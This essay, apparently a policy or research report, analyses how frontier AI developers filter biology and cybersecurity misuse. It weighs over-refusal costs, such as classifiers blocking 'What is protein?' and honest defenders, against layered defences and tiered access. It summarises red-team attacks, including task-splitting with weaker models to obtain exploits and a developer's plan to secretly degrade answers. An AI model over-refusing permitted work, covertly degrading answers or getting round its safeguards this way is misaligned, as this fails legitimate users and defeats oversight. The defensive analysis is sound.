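The filter caught basic biology questions as well as expert research. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered the switch. The news site Silicon Canals reports the same of a request to explain what a prion is. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had recently joined Anthropic, conceded that the safeguards were "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

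Over the following weeks Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules with advice from experts and retrained it. On 7 August it announced that biology-related switches had fallen by about 85%. Anthropic's later *Made with Fable 5.1* applies the figure more narrowly, to harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. Both descriptions suggest that much of the original burden on legitimate users came from an imprecise filter and wasn't necessary to stop experts.

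The update did much less for professional biologists. Fable 5 still redirected requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design, and Anthropic acknowledged that the model wasn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. The company blocks these subjects on purpose, so it may not count a virologist's legitimate question as a false positive when it is blocked. A developer that counts this way can reduce its false positives to almost nothing while its model remains useless to virologists.

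Anthropic argues that the alternative was to delay Fable 5 for weeks or months while it improved the filter. This is a good argument for most users, such as accountants, who lose nothing when a model won't discuss viruses. It is weaker for virologists, because a model that redirects every virology question is hardly more useful to them than a delayed one.

Users have complained about other models too. SC Media's *Anthropic's Opus 4.7 safeguards hinder legitimate use, sparking user complaints* counts more than 30 reports on a software forum in April 2026, including one about computational work on the structure of biological molecules. In the OpenAI forum thread *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, a diabetes researcher wrote that GPT-6 Astra paused for an extra check at every turn and occasionally blocked harmless requests. These complaints show what kinds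 of work the filters interrupt, but not how often, because people whose requests go through have little reason to post.

### Security researchers

In *The safety penalty*, Talos, the threat research group of the networking company Cisco, uses the title term for the friction caused when safeguards meant for the general public obstruct legitimate security work, such as unscrambling deliberately obscured code. Talos advises organisations to track how often their models refuse.

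Defenders can't always avoid refusals by explaining who they are. Promptfoo's *Defensive refusal bias* reports that models refused more often when users said they were authorised, with refusal rates of up to 50%. In one case, a model refused when someone preparing a team for a cybersecurity competition asked for a program that would try default passwords on a network. Models can misclassify such explanations as jailbreaks. There is some basis for this, because the operators of the GTG-1002 campaign also claimed to be testing defences, but it means that honest defenders are refused too.

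Amazon researchers found a way to make Anthropic's Fable 5 model identify software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. After learning of this, the US government imposed export controls on 12 June that barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the model for everyone until 1 July.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the technique exposed only routine defensive work. Anthropic had a strong interest in this conclusion, but others supported it. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and saw a copy of the findings, wrote that the prompts were designed for defensive work, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026).

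Anthropic still trained a new classifier, which blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. The company deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless as a "safety margin", so that an attacker who gets slightly past the filter reaches nothing dangerous. It made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

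In September 2026 Anthropic relaxed the cyber filter for Fable 5.1. Claude Code users could expect the filter to interrupt them about 60% less often per session. Part of this drop came from a policy change rather than better accuracy, because Anthropic now lets the public model look for software flaws. The model still redirects requests to write exploits or carry out penetration tests, in which security staff attack a system with its owner's permission.

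### Costs that refusal rates leave out

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) mentions "reasonable costs" for the company's existing safeguards. These are costs to the company and exclude the burden on users, which refusal rates only partly measure.

Even a low rate of false blocks per request can disrupt a long task. Suppose an AI agent sends 200 requests while it investigates a break-in. If each request has an independent 0.05% chance of being wrongly blocked, the filter has about a 10% chance of interrupting the agent at least once. If the rate per request is 0.5%, that chance rises to 63%.

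Filters slow defenders when they interrupt legitimate work, while attackers may use a model without the same filter. Anthropic tested the flaws in Amazon's report and found that several weaker models, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7, could also identify them. Blocking Fable 5's help with those flaws therefore slowed defenders who relied on Fable without denying attackers anything they couldn't get elsewhere.

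Honest users can change models as well. The diabetes researcher planned to leave Astra for Claude, which also has strong safeguards. Others may choose a model with weaker safeguards, or run an open model that no developer monitors. Their data may then be less secure, and the original developer loses feedback that could help it correct the filter. Nobody seems to have measured how many people switch for this reason.

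Safeguards that block legitimate researchers may also delay their work. Anthropic says Mythos 5 helped its protein designers do parts of their work about ten times faster. If that is right, a laboratory without access could spend ten weeks on a task that would otherwise take one. However, this is Anthropic's estimate of its own product's value, and the laboratory could still use a weaker model, which might reduce the delay.

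How much users lose by using a weaker model depends on the task. In a test of designing new proteins that bind to a target, Anthropic reports 85.1% for Mythos 5.2 and 82.6% for Opus 5.5 without safeguards. In a broader test of scientific work, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Opus 5.5 scored 58.7%.

A developer can reduce false blocks by hiding its safeguards, but users may then come to distrust even good answers, because they can't tell whether a bad one is the model's best effort. At launch, Anthropic planned to make Fable 5's answers worse, without telling users, when requests seemed aimed at developing rival models. It dropped the secrecy after an outcry. In a statement that the software developer Simon Willison quoted on his weblog, the company explained that a visible safeguard has to be robust because attackers can probe it, whereas a hidden one can be narrower and produce very few false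 positives.

Filtering the training data can harm legitimate users more than using a classifier does. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) warns that removing everything with both good and bad uses would severely degrade a model's usefulness for science, medicine and security. A developer can switch off a classifier for a vetted virologist more easily than it can teach the model the virology that was filtered out.

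### Whether narrow filters and exemptions keep the costs small

A developer could argue that filtering only narrow subjects and exempting vetted professionals would avoid these costs. Several results support narrow filters. In *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026), a specialised biology filter blocked 1.0% of 300 harmless prompts about proteins, while a general-purpose filter blocked 11.3%. *BioTIER* (2026), which tested 52 models, concluded that models can refuse more on high-risk topics without refusing more across biology in general.

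Anthropic's benchmark scores also suggest that safeguards hinder most work only slightly. On the broader science test, Mythos 5.2 scored only 0.7 percentage points higher than Fable 5.2, and Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervened. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a programming test, Mythos 5.1 beat Fable 5.1 by about five points. However, a score averaged over many kinds of task, like an average refusal rate, can hide a large loss in virology or penetration testing.

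The evidence for narrow filters is weaker when experts are involved. *BioTIER* acknowledges that the boundary between harmless and dangerous information needs more work. Professional research often falls on that boundary. The specialised filter in *A Blind Spot in Alignment* caught only 92.0% of dangerous requests when testers presented them as legitimate research, which an expert attacker would know how to do. Making the filter stricter to catch the rest would probably raise its 1.0% false-block rate.

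*BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) tested 16 combinations of a model and the software that lets it use tools. These systems often refused routine research but missed many concealed threats, because refusals depended on the wording of a request rather than the biology. A suspicious keyword could trigger a refusal while a hazard hidden in a protein structure file went unnoticed. A safeguard that examined the protein itself might catch more expert attackers and block fewer honest scientists.

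Exemptions help only if they reach the people whose work the filter blocks. In the worked example, the expert filter wrongly blocks 500,000 requests a day. If exemptions covered 90% of these, 50,000 would remain, which is no more than the novice filter wrongly blocks. If they covered 30%, 350,000 would remain.

Developers don't seem to have published the share of legitimate users that their exemptions cover, but access has been limited. Anthropic announced its biology programme with Fable 5 in June and had enrolled its first participants by September. At that point only a set of US organisations could use Mythos 5.1, though life scientists can now apply to use its successor. In April, some approved users complained that Opus 4.7 didn't recognise their cybersecurity exemptions when they connected through their own software.

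Small laboratories may find it hardest to get an exemption. The diabetes researcher complained that administrative or financial obstacles keep many university scientists from getting enterprise access, so they pay for personal accounts instead. A large drug company can assign staff to an application and wait for the result, while a doctoral student with a personal account is more likely to be left with the public filter.

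## Aiming different layers at different attackers

A developer can design each safeguard layer mainly for one class of attacker. In one such design, refusals deal with casual users, while classifiers and bug bounties deal with persistent novices. Account linking and threat intelligence are aimed at organised groups, vetting and logs at privileged users, and model weight security and work with governments at state attackers.

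In the table, "main" marks the layer designed for a given attacker, "some" marks a layer that should still hinder them, and a dash means little or no effect. These ratings are rough judgments.

| Attacker | Refusals | Classifiers, bug bounties | Account linking, threat intelligence | Vetting, logs | Weight security, governments | Only one barrier? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Casual jailbreaker | Main | Some | – | – | – | No |
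| Persistent novice | Some | Main | Some | – | – | No |
| Lone expert with a few questions | – | Some | – | – | – | Yes |
| Organised group using accounts | – | Some | Main | – | – | No |
| Privileged user exempt from classifiers | – | – | – | Main | – | Yes |
| State programme using accounts | – | Some | Main | – | Some | No |
| State programme that steals the weights | – | – | – | – | Main | Yes |

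The lone expert is the only attacker without a safeguard layer aimed mainly at them. The radicalised microbiologist described earlier can word requests like a professional and asks too few questions to leave a pattern. Nobody vets them, because they use an ordinary account. The only obstacle is a classifier designed for novices. A developer could fill this gap by having specialists review flagged conversations on advanced topics, or by giving advanced research help only to verified users.

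The other two single barriers are less fragile than they look. Vetting happens before a privileged user gets access and logging afterwards, so they can work as two barriers if somebody reads the logs. Weight security can also consist of several independent measures.

### Replacing one layer

In the earlier example, three layers each stop 90% of novices and 20% of experts, and 2.66% of attackers get through. Suppose the developer replaces one layer with another that stops 60% of each group. The table shows how many of 1,000 attackers, 950 of them novices, would get through this design and some alternatives.

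| Design | Novices | Experts | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three original layers | 0.95 | 25.6 | 26.6 |
| One replaced by a 60% layer | 3.8 | 12.8 | 16.6 |
| Two replaced by 60% layers | 15.2 | 6.4 | 21.6 |
| One replaced by a layer that stops 90% of experts and 20% of novices | 7.6 | 3.2 | 10.8 |

Replacing one layer with a 60% layer cuts the total to 1.66%. This halves the number of experts who get through but quadruples the number of novices. Replacing a second layer the same way raises the total from 1.66%, because the layers then stop too few novices.

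The first replacement stops about 13 more experts but lets through about three more novices. It therefore reduces total harm unless each novice who gets through adds more than 4.5 times as much harm as an expert does, which is unlikely for biological weapons.

The answer can change if experts are rarer. If they are one attacker in a hundred, the replacement slightly raises the total, from 6.1 to 6.5 per thousand. If they are one in a thousand, it raises the total from 1.5 to 4.3. It then reduces harm only if an expert adds more than about 12 times as much harm as a novice. In the earlier made-up weapons case, the ratio was about 20, so the replacement would still be worthwhile. In the cyber example, the skilled attacker gained only about six times as many break-ins as the novice, so the replacement wouldn't be worthwhile unless skilled attackers also did more damage per break-in.

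A developer that compares layers by their average performance would reject both kinds of replacement. Each original layer stops 86.5% of a typical mix of attackers. The 60% layer stops fewer, and the layer aimed at experts stops only 23.5%, yet replacing an original layer with either one would reduce the total number of attackers who get through.

The developer could also keep all three original layers and add the 60% layer as a fourth. The total would fall to 10.6, compared with 20.6 for a fourth layer of the original kind. But the developer would need a way to exempt the honest specialists whom the extra layer blocks.

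### Who gets which model, and on what evidence

Developers already give different users different safeguards, most visibly in cybersecurity. OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026, with automated identity checks for individuals and more permissive models for a few organisations. In April it added tiers and gave users in the highest ones GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model fine-tuned for security work. At the time, Anthropic was giving its Mythos Preview model to only about 40 organisations, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026).

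OpenAI's scheme is now part of Daybreak, the company's range of security products. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber* describes two tiers, Blue for defensive work and Red for more advanced work, including offensive tasks.

Anthropic instead offers one model in two versions, Fable and Mythos. The table uses Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, as described in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026).

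| Access | Who can get it | What they have to show | What they get |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, standard | Users whose accounts include the model | Nothing about their security work | Help with tasks such as code review and patching |
| Daybreak Blue | Adults and organisations | Individuals: identity, a paid plan and a physical security key. Organisations may have to describe their security work | Fewer refusals for defensive work on models such as GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol |
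| Daybreak Red | Organisations | Separate approval and stronger verification | Fewer refusals on GPT-6 Astra, plus GPT-5.6 Cyber, for work such as penetration tests |
| GPT-6 Cyber | Some Red organisations | A further approval and a verified security setup | A newer model specialised for security |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | The public | Nothing about their work | The model without its riskiest cyber and biology uses |
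| Claude Security | All Claude Enterprise customers | An Enterprise account | Mythos 5.1, for finding and fixing flaws in code |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Vetted individuals and organisations | Acceptance by a trusted access programme | Looser safeguards in the approved field |

Some of OpenAI's requirements are useful against particular attackers. The physical key protects individual accounts from thieves who have only a password, and OpenAI turns off password sign-in for these accounts. For GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI checks that requests come from an approved network address, so a stolen access key isn't enough by itself. Administrators also have to switch Daybreak on for chosen staff or projects, so a firm could approve its security team and leave out the office manager.

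A lone expert with a clean record could probably meet the requirements for Blue, since they can show their own passport, pay for a plan and buy a key. OpenAI limits what this person gains by keeping its most capable models behind Red, which individuals generally can't apply for. To use those models, the expert would need a job at an approved organisation. They would then be a privileged user, and the main obstacle would be their employer's vetting.

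An earlier version of OpenAI's help page reserved the less restricted Astra for Red customers. OpenAI now also allows it for Blue users within a Red-approved organisation, though the newer GPT-6.2 Astra still requires Red access.

Astra's release was staged too. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), OpenAI planned to give it first to a limited set of Daybreak organisations and then, within days, to paying ChatGPT users and developers. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that the public version helped with defensive tasks but blocked exploit creation. Blocking exploit creation matters more than delaying public access, because a few days' head start does little for a hospital that takes months to install a fix.

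OpenAI also prepared for theft. Its *Safety overview* (2026) says the company encrypted Astra's checkpoints, the copies of the weights saved during training. In August OpenAI promised to work with government agencies on testing the model. These steps belong in the last layer of the coverage table, though testing what a model can do doesn't show whether a state could steal it.

### One model with two sets of safeguards

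Access to the restricted version has widened since June 2026. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* says Mythos 5 went at first to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, in collaboration with the US government. Five months later, Anthropic was taking applications from security and biomedical organisations, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

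Fable 5.1 usually passes requests that its classifiers flag to Claude Opus 4.8, as Fable 5 did. The classifiers triggered consistently in all of Anthropic's cyber capability tests, so Anthropic concludes that Fable gives no more cyber help than Opus 4.8 does. That conclusion holds only for requests the classifiers catch, because an attacker who gets past them reaches the same model that vetted customers use.

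Anthropic's safety thresholds don't fully explain the split. In its compliance framework, the company places Mythos 5.1 in the lower of two cyber risk tiers, for models that still depend on human input in large operations. It added the cyber blocks because the model's test results were strong. In biology, it also judged the model below its upper threshold, with some uncertainty, and kept the safeguards from Fable 5.

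Anthropic also uses the task as a clue to who is asking. Fable 5.1 looks for flaws in source code, the text programmers write, but not in compiled programs, which users usually receive. Defenders normally have their own source code, while attackers often have only the compiled program. The clue is weak for open-source software because anyone can read its code. The rule also blocks honest analysts who examine compiled programs.

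Claude Security restricts the task instead of the customer. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) says Enterprise customers can use Mythos 5.2 through Claude Security without joining the cyber verification programme. Ordinary firms get some of the benefit without direct access to the model. A dishonest customer might still scan someone else's open-source code for flaws to exploit.

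The burden on the public has fallen even with the split. Help Net Security also reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing, including about 60% fewer in cybersecurity and 40% fewer in biology. Anthropic says the safeguards are just as robust.

### Attackers who change class

One objection to this design is that attackers can change class. For example, a novice can buy an expert's jailbreak, or an expert can bribe an approved customer's employee.

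In the earlier example, about 75 of the 1,000 attackers would get through the three original layers if one novice in ten used an expert's jailbreak. With one 60% layer in place, about 41 would. The mixed design does better because its new layer stops most attackers regardless of skill.

The layer that stops 90% of experts could do worse. If the jailbreak beats the two novice layers, and the third layer catches only 20% of novices because it detects signs of expert work, such as advanced questions, about 59 attackers would get through. This design was the best in the table when nobody changed class. A layer that works moderately well on everyone may therefore be safer than a specialised one if jailbreaks spread easily.

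Anthropic rates jailbreaks on four measures: how much a technique adds to an attacker's abilities, how many tasks it works on, how much effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily an attacker could find it. This is a good way to decide which jailbreaks to fix before novices copy them. It is less useful against a lone expert, who may need only a narrow, obscure technique that scores low on three of the four measures.

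Attackers can also combine models. Trajectory Labs, a testing firm, spent about 74 hours attacking Fable 5.1 for Anthropic and reported 11 possible breaks. In ten of them, the testers split the task into defensive or educational requests that Anthropic's policy allows, without showing Fable the target. Four of these attempts led to a working exploit, but only after a less capable model had supplied the critical steps. Anthropic expects that weaker models could do about as well without Fable, which would make the result less worrying, but it does not present this as a test result.

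### Redundancy and the cost of testing

Another objection is that aiming each layer at one type of attacker gives up redundancy. In an extreme case, one layer stops 90% of novices and no experts, while another does the reverse. If the novice layer fails for a day, every novice gets through.

When every layer works, the mixed design in the example lets 16.6 attackers through, compared with 26.6 for the original design. If one of the mixed design's two remaining novice layers fails, the number rises to 54. If one of the original design's three layers fails, it rises only to 41.5. The original design is therefore better during such a failure, but a layer would have to be broken about 44% of the time before the mixed design let more attackers through overall.

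This supports designing each layer mainly, but not only, for one type of attacker. Anthropic's 2024 plan was for each layer to catch what the previous ones missed. In the example, most attackers who reach the last layer are experts, so following this plan would mean designing the later layers mainly for experts.

Testing each layer against each class of attacker also takes more resources. If 60 independent attempts by experts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 5%, at 95% confidence. Lowering that upper limit to 1% would take about 300 attempts, all of them failures. A developer can find enough novices for this but probably not enough experts, and repeated attempts by the same team aren't independent.

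Automated tests can measure resistance to persistent attackers with fewer resources. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports how well the model resists attackers with different numbers of attempts, and counts a defence as successful only if every attempt fails. This standard is demanding because a model that withstands 99% of single attempts would withstand 100 independent ones only 37% of the time. But OpenAI ran these tests without the classifiers it uses in practice, and allowing more attempts doesn't simulate an attacker with a virologist's knowledge.

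### Checking a coverage claim class by class

A developer that says its safeguards cover a range of attackers should be able to support the claim for each class. A reviewer could check it as follows, separately for biology, cybersecurity and any other field:

1. List the classes, including any the developer leaves out, and describe each one's skill, money, time, team and access.
2. Follow each attacker's route to the model and cross out the layers they don't meet. A thief doesn't meet the classifiers, for example, and an exempt customer may not either.
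3. For each remaining layer, look for a test by people at least as capable as that class. Clymer and colleagues require this for novices, and the same rule should apply to the others. Check that the requests also fit the class.
4. Look for a test of all the layers together, because parts that work alone can have weaknesses in combination, as the Frontier Model Forum points out. If there is none, use the best layer's miss rate for that class, and multiply the rates only if there is evidence that the layers fail independently.
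5. Estimate what it would cost the attacker to buy a jailbreak, an account or an insider's help. If they can afford it, assess them as a member of the new class too.
6. Remove the best layer and see what is left. If nothing is, record that the class meets only one barrier.
7. Compare the remaining risk with the harm that class could do, and ask the developer why it accepts that risk.

Anthropic's tests of Fable 5.1 are a useful trial of this procedure. In the test relevant to casual users, Anthropic sent the model single harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages, without the production classifiers. The model responded harmlessly to 99.53% of them with the Claude.ai website's instructions, and to 94.67% through the developer interface without those instructions. Refusals therefore seem to be a strong barrier for casual users of the website, and a weaker one for people who connect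 their own software.

To test safeguards against persistent attackers in cybersecurity, Anthropic used an automated attacker that could call the model up to 400 times per session and return to an earlier point after a block. Fable 5.1 was about as robust as Fable 5. Another automated attacker, built by the security company Gray Swan, got useful information on only two of 200 harmful or dual-use questions. These results are encouraging for defence against someone working alone, but 400 calls is far fewer than the 13 million exchanges in MiniMax's copying campaign.

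Trajectory Labs' work is better evidence about skilled attackers. Its testers found no universal jailbreak and got no complete exploit from Fable alone. However, they tried to reproduce exploits for publicly documented flaws, so the results provide little evidence about an attacker who wants help with a new flaw.

All of these robustness tests were attacks on the public model. They support Anthropic's claim for casual and persistent users, and less strongly for skilled users working on known flaws. A reviewer would need other evidence about dishonest Mythos customers, groups with thousands of accounts and anyone who steals the weights.
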